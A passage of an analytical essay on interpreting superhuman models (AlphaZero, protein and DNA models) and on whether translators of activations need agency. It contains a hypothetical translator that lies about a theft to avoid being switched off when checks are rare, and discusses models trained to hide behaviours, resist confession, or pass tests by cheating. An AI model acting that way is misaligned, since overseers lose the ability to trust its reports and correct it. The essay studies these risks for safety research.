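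The last filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from human games, and kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better. This removed another 27.1%, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates. But the test only compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, so a concept that rarely comes up in human games could pass even if grandmasters understand it.

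### Teaching grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
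|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If the changes are whole numbers that fit this pattern and add up to the 11 extra puzzles solved, the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero. That is still fairly good evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

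It's also unclear what caused the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the first puzzles may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The grandmasters had no comparison group, although the student network was compared with networks trained on random positions. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

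In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept behind this puzzle and two of four afterward.

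Players already know how to provoke a pawn move and sacrifice a queen, so AlphaZero may have combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way and given less weight to material and king safety than people do. That would be a milder mismatch with human concepts than the ones that most worry Christiano and colleagues. But Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept will resemble old concepts, because it has to use words for existing ideas.

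Their method selects examples of a concept without describing it, and the players have to work out what the examples have in common. The vector that selects the examples is as narrow as a probe and contains no general knowledge, so most of the understanding has to come from AlphaZero's search and the grandmasters. The researchers chose grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts. The grandmasters were weaker than AlphaZero, which suggests that a receiver doesn't need to match the subject's ability, but may need to come fairly close.

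The idea would be easier for people to understand if a translator put it into words. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested how well language models explain the moves of superhuman chess engines. They scored an explanation by how well the pattern it described carried over to new positions. State-of-the-art models did surprisingly poorly, often because they relied on superficial features of the board.

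The researchers then had the same models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not in another. This nearly tripled the average score without any training, and also worked for Go, draughts and shogi. So broad knowledge wasn't enough to produce a good explanation, and a better way of using the engine's moves made a large difference. But the models explained the engine's moves, not its activations, and a pattern can predict which move an engine will prefer even if the engine doesn't represent that pattern.

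### Known biology in protein and genome models

Biological models outperform people in a different sense. Nobody can work out a protein's shape by looking at its amino acid sequence, but a model can predict it. To find out what such models represent, researchers usually compare sparse autoencoder features with known biology.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared two protein models, one with 8 million parameters and one with 3 billion. The researchers gave each model the same number of features and looked for matches to 476 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. Known concepts were easier to find in the larger model, where 233 had good matches, compared with at most 95 in the smaller one. The larger model may also have more concepts that aren't in the database, but this comparison can't measure that.

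In these tests, the autoencoder finds the features, but the biological understanding comes from the people who annotated the proteins. Features that match no annotation remain unidentified. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that folds proteins and answers questions about their function. Of the features in its folding representations, 13.7% matched known annotations, compared with 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder. The other 86.3% of the trained autoencoder's features had no good match. They could represent undiscovered biology, known biology that is missing from the annotations, or nothing useful.

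A language model can supply descriptions where a database has no match. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features from a protein model with 6 billion parameters. A system of several GPT-5 agents had described all of them, including 2,984 as binding sites and 1,189 as related to catalysis. These descriptions don't mean that GPT-5 understood all the features, because a language model can always write something plausible.

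*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) describes a way to check such descriptions. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, describes what the sequences that most strongly activate a neuron have in common. A simulator then uses the description to predict how strongly new sequences will activate the neuron. Accurate predictions are evidence that the description identifies the right pattern, although it may not explain what the protein model uses the neuron for. GPT-4.1-nano doesn't need to be able to predict protein structures to write the description, but it needs some knowledge of biology and a list of each sequence's properties.

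A feature with a convincing label may not represent quite what people think. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, worked with scientists at the Arc Institute to interpret Evo 2, a model of DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports representations of several known structures, including prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome.

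*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the prophage feature on other genomes. The feature marked prophages clearly in some, but in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated DNA. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on top of Evo 2. The feature is useful, but "prophage" describes it only approximately.

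*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that the features produced by splitting up Evo 2's activations were more interpretable than the raw activations in 42 of 55 tests of genomic concepts.

### A possible finding about Alzheimer's disease

The study that comes closest to learning something new from a biological model is Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. It examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that can help detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Probes showed that Pleiades represents fragment length and methylation, a chemical modification that earlier research had linked to the disease. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find which features mattered for the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with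 fragment length.

To test whether fragment length was useful outside Pleiades, the researchers built a simple classifier from 11 measurements of it. They selected these from 2,478 candidates using data from 81 people, then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar classifier based on methylation. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79), so the test doesn't establish that length works better.

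Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That seems premature because, as Goodfire acknowledges, fragment length may reflect the disease or how the samples were collected, and no laboratory experiment has yet tested the biological explanation.

Even if the finding holds up, it is a new use for an old concept. Researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer, and people can measure it without Pleiades. The translator could therefore be simple. Probes and an autoencoder pointed to fragment length, and human experts supplied the biology that made it interesting, such as the fact that 167 base pairs is a typical length for DNA wrapped around a single protein core. The translator didn't need to diagnose Alzheimer's as well as Pleiades can. Nobody had to explain how fragment length and the disease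 are connected either, which might take much more understanding.

### How far the evidence extends to general models

Chess differs from the SmartVault because every concept in the probing study is a function of the board, and the program that labels the positions has access to the whole board. The person who labels the SmartVault footage can't see behind the screen. Biology is somewhat closer to the SmartVault, because a laboratory can sometimes establish facts that nobody could infer from a sequence. But many of the judgements people would want from a general model, such as whether a plan will have harmful effects years later, have no comparable test.

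Narrow models may be harder to translate in other ways. A general language model learns human vocabulary, whereas AlphaZero's training favoured human chess concepts only because they help it play. Narrow models can also depend heavily on familiar situations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a chess model with 270 million parameters and a rating of 2750, about the level of a leading grandmaster. It plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a different order. A pattern in its activations that seems to represent king safety in ordinary positions might not do so in Chess960. A general model may need concepts that work in more situations, which could make them more like ours.

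In these studies, people could do the interpreting because the subjects were narrow. Chess players could make sense of AlphaZero's examples because they knew chess, and biologists could recognise the importance of fragment length because they knew biology. A general model creates a different problem for the translator because it could combine ideas from both fields in a single plan, or draw on a field where no person is close to its level. Several narrow translators might handle the separate parts, but something would still have to understand how the parts fit together.

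## Whether translation requires agency

A translator that connects ideas from several fields would need broad understanding, but it might still have no goals.

Of all the answers *a* it could give, an agentic translator would give the one whose predicted effects have the highest expected value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *o* is a possible outcome of answer *a*, *P*(*o* | *a*) is the system's estimate of the probability of *o* given *a*, and *U*(*o*) is how much the system favours *o*. A fitted mapping computes *a* = *f*(*h*) from the activation *h* without evaluating possible outcomes.

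Suppose the SmartVault's activations show that the diamond is gone. A correct mapping reports this. Now suppose an agentic translator has the goal of staying switched on, and people will switch it off if it reports a theft. It values being switched off at 0. It values answering that the diamond is safe at 1 if nobody checks and −2 if somebody does. If it expects a check 10% of the time, lying is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so it lies. It tells the truth only if it expects a check more than a third of the time. A perfect record on tests that this translator can recognise as tests would therefore be weak evidence that its other answers are true.

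Searching doesn't by itself make a system agentic. A translator could compare a hundred descriptions and pick the one that best fits an activation, but its choice wouldn't change the activation.

Translation could involve agency in the translator while it runs, in the training that produces it, or in the investigation that finds or checks a translation.

### The translator while it runs

In supervised training, researchers fix the correct answers in advance, and the translator's answers don't affect which examples come next. Training therefore never favours an answer because of what people do after reading it. A linear probe also cannot plan, since it only computes a weighted sum.

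A translator with billions of parameters could contain a learned optimizer, a part of the network that searches for ways to achieve some goal it acquired during training. Training on examples scores only the answers, so a translator that answers correctly in order to achieve such a goal scores as well as one that simply maps activations to concepts. However, the optimizer has to compute both the correct answer and how giving it would serve the goal. The extra computation doesn't improve the score, so there is no obvious reason training would produce it. This argument is weaker for a translator that starts as a general language model, because such a model may already have much of what planning requires.

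The weaker a translator is, the less it can plan. To lie successfully, it would have to represent its own situation, predict how people will respond, and judge whether they are likely to check its answers. A probe can't do any of this. A decoder with 8 billion parameters might do some of it, but researchers can limit the information it has. If it receives only an activation and a question, and checks look exactly like ordinary use, it can't restrict its lies to answers that won't be checked.

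A more specific worry is that a translator copied from its subject inherits the subject's dispositions. If the subject has learned to hide something, the copy may hide it too, even if its training as a translator never rewarded this. Researchers could test this with the 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which were trained to have hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to avoid confessing them. Researchers could build one translator from one of these models and another from the original model, train both the same way, and compare what the two translators report about the altered model.

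It may be safer to copy an earlier version of the subject, as Karvonen and colleagues did when their oracles read models fine-tuned to keep secrets. But this helps only if the earlier version did not yet have the bad disposition.

A translator without goals can also be part of a system that has them. The SmartVault searches for plans that get good scores, and those scores could depend on the translator's answers. Suppose the translator wrongly approves one plan in 10,000. In a search of a million plans, that is about 100 wrong approvals, and the search will choose one of these plans if it scores best. Christiano and colleagues warn that if training produces a human simulator, the vault again has an incentive to tamper with its sensors.

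### Training that rewards results

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the effects of its outputs. A natural language autoencoder, for example, describes an activation and gets a reward when a second model can rebuild the activation from that description. Training therefore selects descriptions for their effect on the second model, although this effect is very narrow.

A translator trained by reinforcement could get high rewards out of habit, without predicting those effects when it writes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous by default, discusses a similar case in animals. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, the failure adjusts many small parts of its brain. The cat may later hunt better by following those adjusted patterns, without imagining the result of each movement.

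Habits can still be harmful if the reward is wrong. If people reward descriptions they find convincing, training will favour convincing descriptions whether or not they are true. A translator trained this way would resemble a human simulator more than a schemer. Rewards that depend only on rebuilding an activation avoid this problem, but as Šekrst and Geld argue, they can still favour descriptions that identify an activation without explaining it.

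In one proposal from the online discussion of eliciting latent knowledge, the model being translated is a predictor, and its own intelligence is meant to produce the translation. Partway through a forecast, the predictor must hand over to a fixed simulation of the person who labels the data. An encoder converts the predictor's state into that person's concepts, the simulated person thinks for a while, and a decoder passes the result back to the predictor, which finishes the forecast.

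The hope is that the simulated person can help only if the encoder gives them an accurate picture of the situation. Training for good forecasts would then also produce a good translation. To get an answer about the diamond, people would run the predictor's final state through the encoder and read what the simulated person believes. The handover happens at random moments during training so that the encoder can't easily treat a request for help differently from a request for a report.

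The proposal's author accepts a counterexample in which the encoder shows the simulated person what several imaginary extra cameras would record. This footage would usually be very helpful and would lead to the right answers in training. But if a thief's trick also fooled the imaginary cameras, the simulated person would believe the diamond was safe even though the predictor represented the theft.

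False information can also be more useful than true information. If the simulated person overestimates every speed by 20%, the encoder can correct for this by reporting 50 km/h as about 42 km/h. The decoder might correct the bias instead, but it isn't guaranteed to. The author thinks there is a 90% chance that every simple design of this kind has counterexamples.

The proposal doesn't require a translator that plans. Its weakness is that training selects translations for their effect on a listener, and the most useful translation isn't always the most faithful to the activations.

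### Finding the translation

Another position in the same discussion is that eliciting latent knowledge becomes one of two larger projects. If the translator has to report what is really in the vault, building it means automating science. If it only has to report what the predictor represents, building it means automating interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. On this view, the second project is preferable, and translators could be trained to imitate human experts in interpretability.

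Translation may require agency because labels alone may not determine the right mapping. A mapping could connect the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs and still get every labelled answer right. With 20 human terms and 20 internal ones, there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to pair them. Singling out one takes at least 62 yes/no answers, which isn't many. But labels can't settle the cases that people can't judge, so someone has to study the network itself for those.

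That kind of study involves choosing experiments. If θ stands for which hypothesis is true and *r* for the result of experiment *e*, the expected information from the experiment is

$$G(e) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_r\left[H(\theta \mid r, e)\right]$$

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose part of a model responds either to all writing about fixing computers or only to informal French, and both explanations are equally likely. An informal French post about a broken printer should activate it either way, so this test provides 0 bits. An English post about the printer provides 1 bit, because the explanations predict different results. An investigator who picks the English post for this reason is choosing an action by its predicted effects, which makes the investigation agentic, if only within a very small world.

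However, choosing tests one at a time has little advantage when all the possible explanations are known in advance. Ten well-designed yes/no tests can distinguish 1,024 explanations, even if someone chooses all ten beforehand. Choosing each test after seeing the previous result helps when a result suggests an explanation that nobody had listed, so agents should help most with unfamiliar concepts.

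### Single-pass explanations and agents that run experiments

Researchers have built agents for this work since at least 2024, when MAIA studied individual neurons in vision models by creating and editing images and observing how the neurons responded. Later systems run similar experiments on language models. *SAGE* (2025) divides the work among GPT-5 agents that explain a feature, design tests, analyse the results and review the explanation. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that examines what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output, and turns successful revisions into skills that it reuses on other features.

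*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compares an agent's explanations of features with single-pass explanations from the same language model. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't, then runs them through the subject model. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures and revises it up to four times.

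| Language model | Features | Single-pass explanation ranked first | A revised explanation ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently helps, but their results don't clearly show this. The single-pass explanation may compete with as many as four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised explanation would rank first 80% of the time by chance. That figure is lower when the agent stops early or its revisions are nearly identical, so the results may still include a real improvement. A second reason for doubt is that the agent revises its explanations in response to the same measures that decide the ranking.

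Individual cases are more persuasive. The single-pass explanation of one feature described it as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature activated only on informal French, which the first explanation hadn't mentioned. For another feature, the single-pass explanation ranked above all the listed revisions, and the agent reported that no single explanation was adequate.

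Correcting an explanation that is too broad doesn't always require an agent. *SAEVerbalizer* describes a feature directly from its vector, without running any experiments. The public database Neuronpedia describes one feature as lasting or eternal states, while the verbalizer describes it as "forever", the word that consistently activates it most strongly. For another feature, the verbalizer correctly gave the prefix "gu-", which appears in unrelated words such as "guarana" and "gucci". These examples were selected, but they show that a single pass can sometimes find a precise pattern.

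*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between an agent and a single-pass version, both using Claude Opus 4.1, on six tasks that human researchers had already studied. In one task, the model being studied has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude had to explain what particular parts of the model do, such as attention heads, which control what information moves from one word to another. The agent designed its own experiments and used 6,382 tool calls in total. The single-pass version received the results of standard experiments and wrote its explanation immediately. The two versions matched the human explanations about equally well.

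The human explanations aren't always right. One head had been described in published work as attending to the previous word, but that word received the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. So Haklay and colleagues also measured whether heads that a system had grouped together could swap weights without much effect on the model. Higher scores mean that heads in the same group are more alike than heads in different groups. Averaged over the five tasks where they used this test, human experts scored 0.13, the agent −0.01, the single-pass version −0.03 and random groups −0.24.

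Claude had memorised the published findings for at least one task, which could hide any advantage from experimenting. But on that task, both versions did much worse when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise, so memory can't explain all of their success.

The researchers had also already chosen useful experiments for the single-pass version. The result suggests that when people know which experiments to run, an agent's own choices add little. It is less informative about unfamiliar concepts, where choosing the experiments may take most of the effort.

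### Agents that audit whole models

In *AuditBench*, an agent has to discover what is wrong with a model rather than explain a part already selected for it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one other tool. It then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

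With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Tools that read or change activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

Activation oracles made a large difference in some cases. When one model was biased against AI regulation, the agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs without an oracle and 14 of 16 with one. The oracle described activations and the agent decided what to ask the model next, so the oracle didn't have to plan an investigation.

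A useful translation didn't always lead the agent to a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Features in its activations represented the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are closely related to the cheating, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The agent succeeded most often when it had fewer decisions to make. One tool has a model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to decide how to use this tool, it left the tool unused in two thirds of the runs, and its overall success was no better than with chat alone. When a second language model automatically wrote many varied texts instead, success rose to 58.0%, the highest in the study. So an investigation needs varied tests, but a fixed procedure can sometimes produce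 them better than an agent. More capable agents may narrow the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect.

An agent that revises its hypotheses freely can also find one that passes by luck. If a meaningless hypothesis has an even chance of being right on each of 24 prompts and needs 18 correct to pass, it passes about 1.1% of the time. If the agent tries 100 such hypotheses, the chance that at least one passes is about 68%. The winner then has about a 1.1% chance of passing again on 24 new prompts. A simple program can run this final check if the agent doesn't choose the prompts.

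### Whether difficult thinking leads to agency

Yudkowsky thinks agency is hard to keep out of any system that solves sufficiently difficult problems. Such problems contain many smaller ones, and training tends to find general patterns that solve many of them at once. He thinks the most useful ones include searching for actions that lead to a desired result. A system with that ability can use it for other purposes. He compares this to training a system to drive red cars, which would also make it nearly able to drive blue ones.

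He wouldn't be satisfied if such a system only wrote plans for people to carry out. If it selects plans by their results, the danger comes from the plans, and it makes little difference who carries them out.

But Yudkowsky also allows for exceptions. The part of the brain that recognises objects does little or no planning. He thinks a system could plausibly prove theorems at a superhuman level without being agentic, and that a system that only interprets data from experiments it didn't influence might be less dangerous than one that designs experiments. A translator in use looks more like these exceptions than like a planner, because its answer can't change the activation it interprets. Searching for a translation is closer to designing experiments.

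Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, expects understanding and agency to separate more easily. He argues that people seek power partly because of how they evolved, and that training systems to answer questions would do little to develop traits such as long-term memory or a detailed model of themselves.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagree about how good at science training can make a system without much general intelligence. Ngo expects narrow systems to become better at research than people of low intelligence. Since all people have similar brains, he would find it odd if progress then stopped just before the level of great scientists. Yudkowsky suspects that narrow systems would stop improving before they matched even the least capable people. If Yudkowsky is right, finding translations for truly new concepts will probably take general intelligence, which he expects to bring agency with it.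 If Ngo is right, narrow systems might find many of these translations.

Their 2021 discussion used GPT-3 as its main example. Later language models are much more capable, but they are also more general, and developers increasingly train them to act as agents. The models' progress therefore doesn't show how capable a narrow system could become.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, applies a similar argument to translators. He expects an AI system's abilities to improve suddenly at some point, partly through knowledge it builds up for itself, much as human knowledge grew through culture rather than genetic change. A translator that worked before might then stop working. He compares this to scientists who learn to read the visual cortex of an evolving animal, then find their tools useless when its descendants invent abstract mathematics.

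If the translator does keep up, it has to understand an alien mind. Soares thinks this would probably take capabilities that would first appear in systems that had made the same sudden jump. People would then have to make sure the translator stayed honest through its own jump, which is the problem they wanted it to solve.

The argument is mainly about capability, and it supports a conclusion about agency only if Yudkowsky is also right that such capability brings agency with it. It also assumes that the subject model changes suddenly. If the model changes gradually, researchers might be able to update a simple translator as new concepts appear.

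Soares describes a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to build AI as a collection of separate services, none of which pursues goals about the future, though he warns that he may be misrepresenting it. A translator would be a natural example of such a service. Soares replies that the services will either be too limited to matter or include one capable enough to raise the whole problem again. Current probes and oracles fall between these extremes, since they are useful without being that capable. But Soares is concerned with much stronger models, and no current experiment can show whether translators for those models will also be useful without being that capable.

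Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another alternative, Scientist AI, in 2025. It would have no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For translation, it could estimate the probability that an activation represents a theft. It could also estimate how informative each possible experiment would be, and people would choose which ones to run.

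Yudkowsky's objection to written plans would apply to that last step, because ranking experiments by their expected results already involves a search over consequences. But how agentic the system is also depends on the goal of that search. It can score an experiment on a saved copy of a model purely by how well the experiment distinguishes two explanations, without valuing what people do afterwards. A system built this way would be agentic only in the limited sense that a noughts-and-crosses program is. The main dispute is whether a system capable enough to interpret a superhuman model would stay that limited.

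### Where agency seems necessary

A translator doesn't appear to need agency when it runs, however large or knowledgeable it is, because it describes activations that its answer doesn't change. Training doesn't appear to need a translator that plans either, and supervised methods don't reward the effects of its answers. Agency seems hardest to avoid when searching for translations of unfamiliar concepts, because someone has to invent explanations and choose experiments that could disprove them. People can do that themselves as long as they understand enough to know what to test.

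Even if an agent searches for a translator, people can freeze the one it produces, test it on cases the agent didn't choose, and run it without the agent. This works less well the faster the model being translated changes. If that model is finished, the frozen translator can stay in use for as long as the model does. If the model keeps learning and forming new concepts, the agent has to keep searching, and people have to keep trusting or checking what it finds.
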